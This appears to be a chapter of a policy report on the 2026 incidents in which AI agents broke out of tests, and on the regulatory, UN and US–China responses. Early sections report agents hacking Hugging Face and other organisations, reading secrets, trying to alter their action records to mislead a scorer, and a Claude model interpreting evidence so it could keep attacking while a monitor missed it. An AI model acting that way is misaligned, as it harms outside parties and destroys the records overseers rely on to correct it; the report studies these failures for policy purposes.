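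The warning signs began two months earlier. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) starts on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in a shared software system. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared system. OpenAI's staff rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the agents' message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board and were reaching the internet again.

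Over the following days, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reported. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords, inside OpenAI and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. OpenAI said that none of its customers' data was affected. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on the company's site.

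Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, worried about whether its own data was safe, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and disclosed this publicly on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

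For its investigation, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the safeguards on commercial frontier models blocked the material because it contained so many attack commands. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Zhipu, on its own machines. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. The case is still one of the better arguments for open weights, because the victim of an attack needed a model that no supplier could restrict.

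The agents' motive is partly in dispute. OpenAI first said the agents attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. It then asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the week of 7 to 13 July. The groups found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that 700 of them had joined the attack. But the agents already knew how to produce the answers. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look honest, and they tried to alter the records of their actions, as Forlini reported.

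OpenAI accepted much of this in August, and added that its scorer did not make the check the agents anticipated, so the attack gained them nothing. The correction matters for oversight because a developer can deal with stolen answers by guarding them better, but agents that tamper with records undermine the evidence that any inspector would use. At least one agent wrote in its reasoning as it worked that the attack was "arguably unauthorized".

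OpenAI found some of the causes in its own methods, including training that had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. The agents also rarely gave up, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave them. The outside researchers studied only one week, so the account of the missed warnings in May and June comes mostly from OpenAI.

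OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It paused its largest planned training run of that kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also delayed its next major model, Astra.

### Anthropic's incidents and a British one

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to search its own records. A week later, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It had found the cases among 141,006 test runs. In one case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, 15 real systems installed harmful software that Claude had published. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had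 noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic had told these models they had no internet access, but a mistake in a contractor's setup had left the connection open, so the models had not broken out. The company therefore judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January, and had searched about 481 million transcripts without finding others as serious. Its researchers also re-ran parts of the worst incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and gave the model clearer signs that the targets were real. It kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless about harm. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80%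 of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

The company deserves credit for publishing this, but a regulator who relied on the July statement would have blamed the incidents on a badly configured network. Anthropic's tests before release had not detected misalignment this severe either. One of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor concluded from the model's written reasoning that nothing was real.

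Agents also went beyond the limits of a government test. On 25 July Britain's AI Security Institute started a hacking test in which it deliberately gave agents internet access but did not tell them how they were allowed to use it. The institute noticed the unauthorised activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. It later counted 19 such events. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the institute's testing. A law that required more testing would create more chances for such accidents unless it also set standards for test sites.

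### What outsiders and employees revealed

On 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written to a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, where the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts. OpenAI admitted the next day that it had never made the episode public and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

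On 25 September, two days after the Security Council's meeting on AI safety, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission websites, and data from the Census Bureau, in unexpected ways. It said the agents had seen only public information. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a crude hack on a website of the Education Department's civil rights office and failed. The department found no sign of an effect. Transluce also described activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at five states' websites, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*).

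These cases were much milder than the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed was ordinary research on public pages. The cases probably had more political effect than their severity justified because they involved government websites. Former officials had warned in August that agents might accidentally intrude on government systems, according to *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

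Four days later, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the July attack, warning that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. The employees said no new protections followed. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) later traced some staff concerns about security to before ChatGPT's release.

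OpenAI replied that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems. The employees were anonymous, but the newspaper had seen the messages. OpenAI's own timeline also shows at least two later occasions when staff noticed something wrong and the tests continued. It is less clear whether the measures the employees wanted would have stopped the attack. Whistleblower protections like those in California's SB 53 do not require executives to act on a warning.

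### The White House accord and the new name for AI

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, the day the *Times* report appeared. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

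1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether people fix the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

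The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write shared standards. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord creates no legal duty, though the signatories accepted that governments might one day turn the measures into law. For now, a company that drops its outside auditor risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure. That displeasure could be a real threat, since the government had recently tried to expel Anthropic from federal work, but a company cannot know in advance what will provoke it.

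All six companies had made promises about safety before, and some were already under legal duties.

| Source of the duty | What a company must or should do | Penalty for failure |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Test new models before release, partly with outside experts | None specified |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Set limits on severe risk, and not develop or deploy a model that cannot stay within them | None |
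| EU AI Act | Evaluate the most capable models, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord, 2026 | Maintain four layers of control and auditing | None in law |

The accord improves on the earlier promises in some ways. The 2023 commitments dealt mainly with tests before release, while the July attack came from a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The accord applies to models during training, directly addresses unintended hacking, and makes a board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. A separate team that follows up on alerts is a sensible response to what happened on 27 June.

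The accord, as Mascellino describes it, only commits companies to fixing problems. That makes it weaker on the most important point than the Seoul commitments, which all six companies had accepted and which included a promise to stop. Several of the companies had already weakened their promises to pause, so the accord may reflect what they were still willing to sign.

OpenAI also had commitments to state officials. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposes much of what OpenAI does, argued that state attorneys general had already obtained promises from the company about the very decisions that went wrong, such as how to test an unreleased model and how soon to resume afterwards. Promises to an attorney general are easier to enforce than promises to the public.

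On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that makes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the government's preferred term for AI in official documents, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). He also called on Congress to write the name into law. The order does not change what companies may do, but it will cause confusion, because under the new terminology the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence sounds like a call to ban all AI, including spam filters.

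### Subpoenas, investigations and the research exemption

Alabama took the first legal steps in the United States. In late August its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and other attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents, Axios reported.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how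 it designs its models.

The FTC is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which does not fit the incidents well. The agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and Hugging Face was not a consumer that had bought a faulty product. The agency would have a stronger case if a company had misled customers about its safeguards. The accord could also gain some legal force this way, because a company that advertises the accord's four layers of control without having them may be deceiving the public.

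The inquiry also seems inconsistent with the accord. The president told companies to police themselves, and about two weeks later the FTC confirmed that it was investigating two of them. Anthropic has particular reason to be suspicious after its court fight with the Pentagon. The FTC's questions are still reasonable for any company whose models broke into other people's computers.

Congress played a smaller role. Federal law imposed no safety duties on frontier developers when the six executives signed the accord, and that day Trump asked Congress only for the new name.

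The European Commission has stronger powers. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover these incidents. The law exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so that laboratories can experiment without involving a regulator. OpenAI's prototype was never going to reach the market, which makes it a good example of what the exemption protects. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test stops being laboratory work once agents run code on another company's servers.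 The companies can answer that they never meant to test anything in the real world, and that an accident does not turn a laboratory test into a real-world one.

The Commission's position seems stronger on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, than on the prototype. Another difficulty is that the Commission could not fine developers of such models until 2 August, after the attack. If the exemption covers all of this, the EU's rules have a large gap, because companies keep their most capable models in-house for months before selling them, and the summer's worst incident happened in that period.

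### The British test of 1 December

The models improved while lawyers argued about the July attack. On 1 December, Britain's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, imitates a well-protected company, and the institute had not planted any way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research to do so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the July attack, never succeeded.

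The conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were trying to stop them, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute intended. A company with an alert security team might do better, although Hugging Face had one and the agents reached dozens of its servers before the team shut them out.

The institute said the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. Until April, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network. OpenAI had strengthened its containment since the summer, but the models it now had to contain were much better at breaking out than those that escaped in July. Under Trump's June order, American officials could examine such a model before its release only if the company agreed.

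### Whether companies can police themselves

David Sacks, who had fought the June order, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety with the accord, and credited Trump's leadership. Huang said at the signing ceremony that "trust and innovation are not in conflict", Basu reported. A company that sells AI to banks and hospitals has a commercial reason to prevent its agents from attacking strangers, because it loses business if they do.

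A better argument for self-regulation is that the companies have the evidence. Only Anthropic could search 481 million of its own transcripts, and it began the search on its own initiative. OpenAI gave outside researchers about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. Companies that expect a subpoena after every admission may search less thoroughly for problems or record fewer of them. The rules would also be hard to write. Anthropic calls the underlying research "unsettled science", and a detailed law from early 2026 would probably have addressed the wrong dangers.

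Still, the events of these months mostly support the critics. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, outsiders revealed the wiki episode, and Anthropic's first assessment of its own models was too favourable. OpenAI's executives reportedly prioritised a release date over a warning about monitoring. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) blamed the company's greed and a government that did nothing to stop it. Competition probably also played a part, since any delay would have helped OpenAI's rivals.

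The companies have said they need help coordinating. Anthropic supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", and OpenAI has said it supports a slowdown, according to Huamani and Burke. Regular meetings about best practices will not get rivals to slow down together. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

Outside auditors could help, depending on the terms they work under. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study a single week. Anthropic later gave METR at least eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from employees. A company that wanted a lenient audit could offer terms like OpenAI's and still say it had an independent auditor. A regulator could set minimum terms for all companies, as Illinois may do for its compulsory audits.

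In July, OpenAI already had a monitoring tool and a board committee on safety and security, which resembled the first and last of the accord's layers. The tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the worst of the attack, but people decided to continue the test. No existing law would have involved a regulator that day. But a large fine for ignoring such an alert would give the people on duty, and the executives who set their deadlines, a stronger reason to stop a test.

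## The Security Council debate and the US–China talks of 2026

Diplomats also discussed the AI agents that broke out of tests in the summer of 2026. Over four days in late September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected global control of AI, the heads of leading AI companies asked the Security Council for international rules, and the White House announced it would set up a channel with China for AI incidents.

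### What four speakers asked of the Security Council

Earlier Council meetings on AI had been broader. Britain called the first in July 2023 and the Biden administration the second in December 2024, as Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) noted. At a third, in September 2025, speakers worried most about the misuse of AI and its use in weapons, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

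France called the Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI is a matter for the Council because it gives more people access to expertise on cyber attacks and on biological and chemical weapons. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

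Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and Yoshua Bengio briefed the Council. Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei called it a possible risk to humanity as a whole, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

All four wanted governments to learn about AI incidents faster. Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident and a shared way to report one. Altman wanted quick, accurate reporting and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to warn each other about new weaknesses. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Delangue, whose company had been attacked by OpenAI's agents in July, suggested that companies should have to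 share complete agent traces. These are step-by-step records of what an agent did. Full traces would help defenders most, but they also contain working attack methods, so somebody would have to decide who may read them.

Amodei wanted governments to begin with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They would then build ways to assess frontier models and check that others keep their promises, and agree on common tests for misuse and loss of control. The first step is easier than it looks because the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already forbids states to develop such weapons by any means. The second step is harder, since the convention has no inspectors and governments have failed for decades to agree on any.

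Bengio asked for much more, saying that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as safe to deploy. In the full text he published, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he also called for licences for frontier AI, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and for compulsory liability insurance. A licence for training would have covered even the unreleased prototype involved in the July attack. Insurance is less promising for the worst cases. American law caps what nuclear operators and their insurers must pay after an accident, because no private insurer would cover an unlimited loss.

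The speakers disagreed about whether companies could slow down alone. Bengio told the Council that the race was a product of the companies' own choices, "not a law of nature." "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, but added that nobody should count on it. Roytburg reported that Altman partly supported him, saying that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Anthropic had taken the opposite view in February, when it dropped its promise to pause.

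Delangue also disagreed with the other two executives about openness. He thought the greatest danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted more open-source AI and warned against frightening people with science-fiction imagery. All three companies had a commercial interest in the question, since Hugging Face distributes open models and OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed ones. Roytburg pointed out that large, well-funded companies could most easily meet the testing regime that OpenAI and Anthropic proposed.

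### How governments answered

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that the executives were telling governments not to leave preventing disaster to them, and that "they are right". He promised to make control of AI central to the G20's work when Britain leads the group in 2027, aiming for a single set of global standards. Barrot said that people's ability to understand, assess and control AI had to keep pace with its capabilities (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). He wanted states to write common rules within the UN.

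Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". He accepted international dialogue as long as it did not "drift toward global governance". The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

Trump's speech and Kratsios's statement are compatible, but the difference matters for diplomacy. Under Kratsios's version, American officials could still exchange warnings and agree on technical standards with other governments, but they would refuse a body with authority over American companies. The United States had called the Council together to discuss AI in December 2024, so the change came with the new administration, even as the evidence of danger grew.

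China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke mostly about access. He said that countries should be free to choose their AI suppliers, and he condemned attempts to form "a petty us-vs.-them clique in the tech sector". He also wanted tech giants to accept regulation and public oversight, according to Channel Africa's *AI beyond human control threatens global security, UN warned*. Fu asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation on risks from within AI systems and from their use. He said people must always keep the final decision in military affairs. These points come from Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), a Chinese-language account that does not include *shikong*, the term for loss of control that Xi had used in Shanghai two months earlier.

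Pakistan's foreign minister said that the first priority was to "retain human judgment and control" over AI, and warned against denying countries access to technology. Russia's representative agreed that people should control AI but wanted each state to decide how, with any international talks held between governments and decided by consensus. Requiring consensus would let any one state block an agreement, and limiting the talks to governments would exclude companies, which hold most of the evidence.

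Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, made the most direct case for the Council's involvement. He said that the UN's founders could not have foreseen AI, but that a technology that could change warfare fell within the Council's mandate. He called the Council's work on AI "conflict prevention" and rejected the complaint that it duplicated other UN talks.

The Security Council can impose duties on every state, and in 2004 it used this power to require all countries to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups. It could pass a similar resolution on AI and biological weapons. But any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and Kratsios's speech suggests that the United States would veto any that created something like a regulator. The September meeting was a briefing, where members hear speakers and state their positions but do not have to make a decision.

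The Council also moved on to other subjects fairly quickly. AI was one of several topics at its 24 November open debate on conflict resolution and rapid technological change. Fu again defended every country's right to peaceful technology and opposed "technological barriers", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

### The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue

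In August 2025 the General Assembly created the UN's two permanent forums for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with Bengio as one of its two chairs. It summarises research in an annual report and shorter briefs. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and campaigners together to discuss policy. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027.

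The panel's main advantage is its speed. It published an account of the July attack in September, as the General Assembly opened, so ministers could discuss the attack using a text that neither the US nor the Chinese government had written. This helped because OpenAI's first explanation had been partly wrong.

Neither forum can compel anyone to act. The panel cannot demand a company's records, inspect a data centre or test a model without permission, so it depends on what companies and outside researchers publish. The General Assembly also told it to be "non-prescriptive", meaning that it may describe risks but not recommend policies, so Bengio was speaking only for himself when he called for licences. The dialogue can summarise its discussions but cannot make binding rules. Both forums are limited to civilian AI, which excludes autonomous weapons and military hacking.

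These limits were needed to win broad support, but they did not satisfy the United States, which voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, meanwhile listed runaway AI as one of three "existential threats", beside climate change and inequality. In the Copenhagen School's terms, this was a securitising move on humanity's behalf, but he had no exceptional measure to offer because the member states had not given him one.

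### The September agreement between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi held three summits in 2026. The second, in Washington in late September, produced the first agreement between their governments on handling AI incidents.

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, prepared it with China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York the weekend before. Bessent said that the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI. Officials had met in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, so the ministry must have meant the first with this administration or in this format. Its omission of Geneva suggests that those talks had little lasting effect.

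Trump did not prepare the public for an agreement. On the morning of 24 September he posted that AI would be a big topic with Xi, but wrote, "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He claimed that China held the same position and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). A few hours later Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

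The White House published the results late on 25 September. The two sides agreed to create a dialogue on "risks and benefits", due to meet next by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Officials did not explain which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Both governments announced the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

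The two governments used different terms to describe the agreement. The White House referred to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and said both sides had agreed to use this name. Four days later Trump made it the American government's official term. But Xi had spoken of AI at the White House, and Xinhua still used "artificial intelligence (AI)" in November when it reported Fu's speech at the UN. Either China agreed to the new name only for this dialogue, or the White House overstated what China had accepted.

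Because nobody has announced a superintelligence in the ordinary sense of the word, an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that an ordinary AI agent had caused it and that it was therefore not an "SI incident". A definition of the term in both languages would solve this.

Xi's remark and the American text also differed in emphasis. Xi spoke of keeping people in control, which sounds more ambitious but requires no specific action. The American text dealt with a practical procedure for accidents. Reducing the danger would require both, because a principle alone cannot help during an accident, and a channel for handling accidents does not prevent them.

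Chips were the other subject. Xi came to Washington wanting looser American export controls, which Roytburg listed among Xi's top requests. This goal gave China a reason to cooperate on AI incidents, because a reputation for responsibility strengthens the case for selling it chips. American officials therefore had reason to wonder what China would want in return for each further step.

### Shenzhen and military decisions

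Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Accounts of the meeting differ enough that it is easy to overstate what the two leaders are known to have agreed.

| Source | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Both leaders thought some "joint guardrails" were needed | His own remark, without details |
| Bessent | People must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | His own account of what the leaders agreed |
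| China's account | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | Published by the Chinese side |
| Statements released after the talks | No agreement on military decisions | Written |

In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Catherine Thorbecke reported Trump's remark and the Chinese account. In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026), Voice of America reported Bessent's claim and noted that no written statement contained it.

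Bessent may well have described the conversation correctly. Leaders often agree on things that their officials never write down, and Fu had told the Security Council much the same about military AI in September. But a diplomat who later wanted to hold either government to the agreement would have no text to quote. By contrast, both governments published the much narrower nuclear statement that Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024.

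The wording would matter a great deal if anyone wrote it down, because a person can be "involved" in a decision by choosing a target, by approving a target that a machine has chosen, or by watching a screen with a few seconds to press a stop button. Fu's formula, that people keep the final decision, seems to exclude the last of these. China's phrase "always under human control" may mean something different, since Chatham House interprets it in Chinese policy as control by Party bodies.

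US domestic policy makes the claim harder to interpret. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had objected to a supplier setting limits on autonomous weapons, so it could accept a limit that the president had negotiated without contradicting itself. But a government that had fought to keep its options open would probably want a loose definition of "involved".

Other governments had more urgent reasons to care. In September, Guterres warned of "killer robots". Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, told the General Assembly that AI might soon begin to decide what happens on the battlefield. A private understanding between Trump and Xi would not help Ukraine, because Russia was not a party to it.

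### A hypothetical incident

Suppose an American company is testing a new model's hacking skills, and some of the AI agents escape and enter the network of a power company in southern China. Chinese engineers then find an intruder working through American cloud servers. The intruder might be a criminal gang, an American intelligence agency, or software that nobody told to attack. The channel exists to help China's leaders find out which before they retaliate.

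The two governments would first need a rule for when a state has to use the channel. Bessent spoke of incidents that affect national security, and Amodei of those significant to global security. Neither phrase settles this case, because the power has not gone out. A rule that required actual damage would bring the warning too late, while one that covered every unauthorised act by an agent would produce too many trivial reports. The British AI Security Institute counted 19 such acts in a single test in July. A workable rule might cover any entry by an AI agent into the other country's government systems or critical infrastructure, whether or not it did harm.

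Someone must also receive the message and be able to act on it. Bessent and He negotiated the agreement, but neither runs a centre that responds to hacking around the clock. In Washington, the Treasury, the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security and CAISI could all claim responsibility, and responsibility in Beijing is scattered too. The two governments are also working on military crisis communications, so a Chinese official who suspected an attack would have to choose between two channels. Each country needs one office, staffed day and night, with the authority to order a company to shut down a test.

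The time limit is harder than it sounds, because the country where the agents came from may not know that anything has happened. In July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face announced it. If the same delay occurred here, a rule that required Washington to warn Beijing within 24 hours of identifying the source would allow silence until Sunday:

Tuesday + 4 days to trace the agents + 1 day to report = Sunday.

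China's leaders would be unlikely to wait that long with an intruder in the power grid, so the victim has to be able to trigger the deadline for a response. China would send the technical details on Tuesday, and American officials would have to answer within hours, even if only to confirm that they were asking every large developer to check its tests. They would also need the power to make developers answer. When the two governments announced the channel, no federal law required developers to report such incidents, and California's usual 15-day deadline would be too slow.

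Finally, Beijing would need some reason to believe the reply. If Washington reported on Wednesday that the agents came from a company's test and that the company had stopped it, Chinese engineers could pick several moments from their own server records and ask what the agents did at those times. If the company's traces matched the server records, the agents almost certainly came from that test. The company could also immediately give China a digital fingerprint of its complete records, which would reveal later tampering without revealing the contents. A more limited form of Delangue's idea of sharing traces would be useful here.

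A match would make an innocent explanation more believable, but it would still not prove that the attack was an accident. An intelligence agency could run its operation inside a commercial test and blame runaway software. The agents might also have altered the company's records, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July. And both sides would lose something by cooperating, because China would learn from the traces how good the model was at hacking, and the Americans would learn from China's questions how much Chinese engineers had noticed.

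The channel would help least with open-weight models. If the agents ran on a model that someone in a third country had downloaded, Washington and Beijing might both have no records to share, though they could at least tell each other that.

### Reasons for hope and doubt

The summit in Washington brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts cited by CBS News thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Roytburg saw an early sign that the administration was more willing to cooperate in private than in public. The Center on International Cooperation suggested that the US–China agreement, coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's slower processes might eventually converge. That is possible, but it would require Washington to accept a UN role its officials had just argued against.

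Nuclear accidents offer an encouraging but imperfect precedent for reporting AI incidents. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention that requires states to report accidents likely to affect other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed. The convention applies to releases that could be of "radiological safety significance" to another state. That wording is also imprecise, so vague initial terms need not make an agreement fail. But Sweden detected the radiation from Chernobyl before Moscow admitted anything, and governments have a strong reason to report what they know their neighbours will discover. Many AI incidents leave no such trace, and some victims of the Claude intrusions learned of them only from Anthropic.

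The record of US–China hotlines is less encouraging. In August 2022 China suspended several official dialogues, including talks on climate change, because the speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing cuts off communication to show displeasure, whereas American officials tend to think communication is most useful during a quarrel. If either side could switch off an AI incident channel during a dispute over Taiwan or chips, the channel would fail when an accident was most likely to look like an attack.

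## How far attention to AI safety rose, and why

About two in three speakers at the UN's General Debate raised AI in September 2026, but many were asking for access to it. Studies of parliaments, official documents and public opinion clearly show that attention to AI has grown. Attention to safety has probably grown too, though nobody has measured it well. People disagree bitterly about whose money was behind that increase.

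### AI in 33 parliaments

The best figures on legislatures come from *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, September 2026), which covers 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries include the United States, Britain, India and Japan, but not China.

Searches in each country's languages found 19,411 speeches that might be about AI. A language model then picked out 5,317 that connected AI with work, meaning jobs, wages, skills, productivity and control over employees. In a sample of 538 speeches, its relevance labels matched a human coder's 97.8% of the time.

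AI's share of substantive speeches rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. The share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose faster, from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying the two figures for each year shows where the growth came from:

| Share of all substantive speeches | 2023 | January–April 2026 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in total | 1.06% | 1.70% | +0.64 |
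| AI and work | 0.19% | 0.57% | +0.38 |
| AI without work | 0.87% | 1.13% | +0.26 |

Speeches about AI and work account for about 60% of the growth (0.38 of 0.64 percentage points). The remaining quarter of a point covers safety, copyright, deepfakes, weapons, schools and everything else. A speech about jobs can also mention loss of control, so safety's part in the growth could be larger than that. But parliaments tripled the share of speeches about AI and work, and they could have done that without saying anything more about safety.

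The study is a poor measure of attention to AI safety for other reasons too. Its search terms were deliberately broad and included automation, and its coding had no category for misuse, malfunction or loss of control. The nearest category, "regulation and restriction", covers measures such as robot taxes and limits on surveillance at work. It made up 21.8% of the responses speakers proposed, compared with 55.2% for investment and adoption. The data end three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

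Most leaders had come to mention AI, but few legislators spent much time on it. The gap between 1.7% of parliamentary speeches and two-thirds of UN speeches exaggerates the difference in attention. A leader at the General Debate gives one long speech about the state of the world, which counts if it includes a single sentence on AI, while most parliamentary speeches deal with that day's agenda.

Chueri and Törnberg found a familiar division between parties on AI and work. Conservative, liberal and radical-right parties mostly wanted to promote AI, while the radical left wanted to restrict it. These findings probably do not apply to AI safety, which has produced stranger alliances, such as the one between Steve Bannon and Susan Rice in 2025.

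### What official texts mean by "safety"

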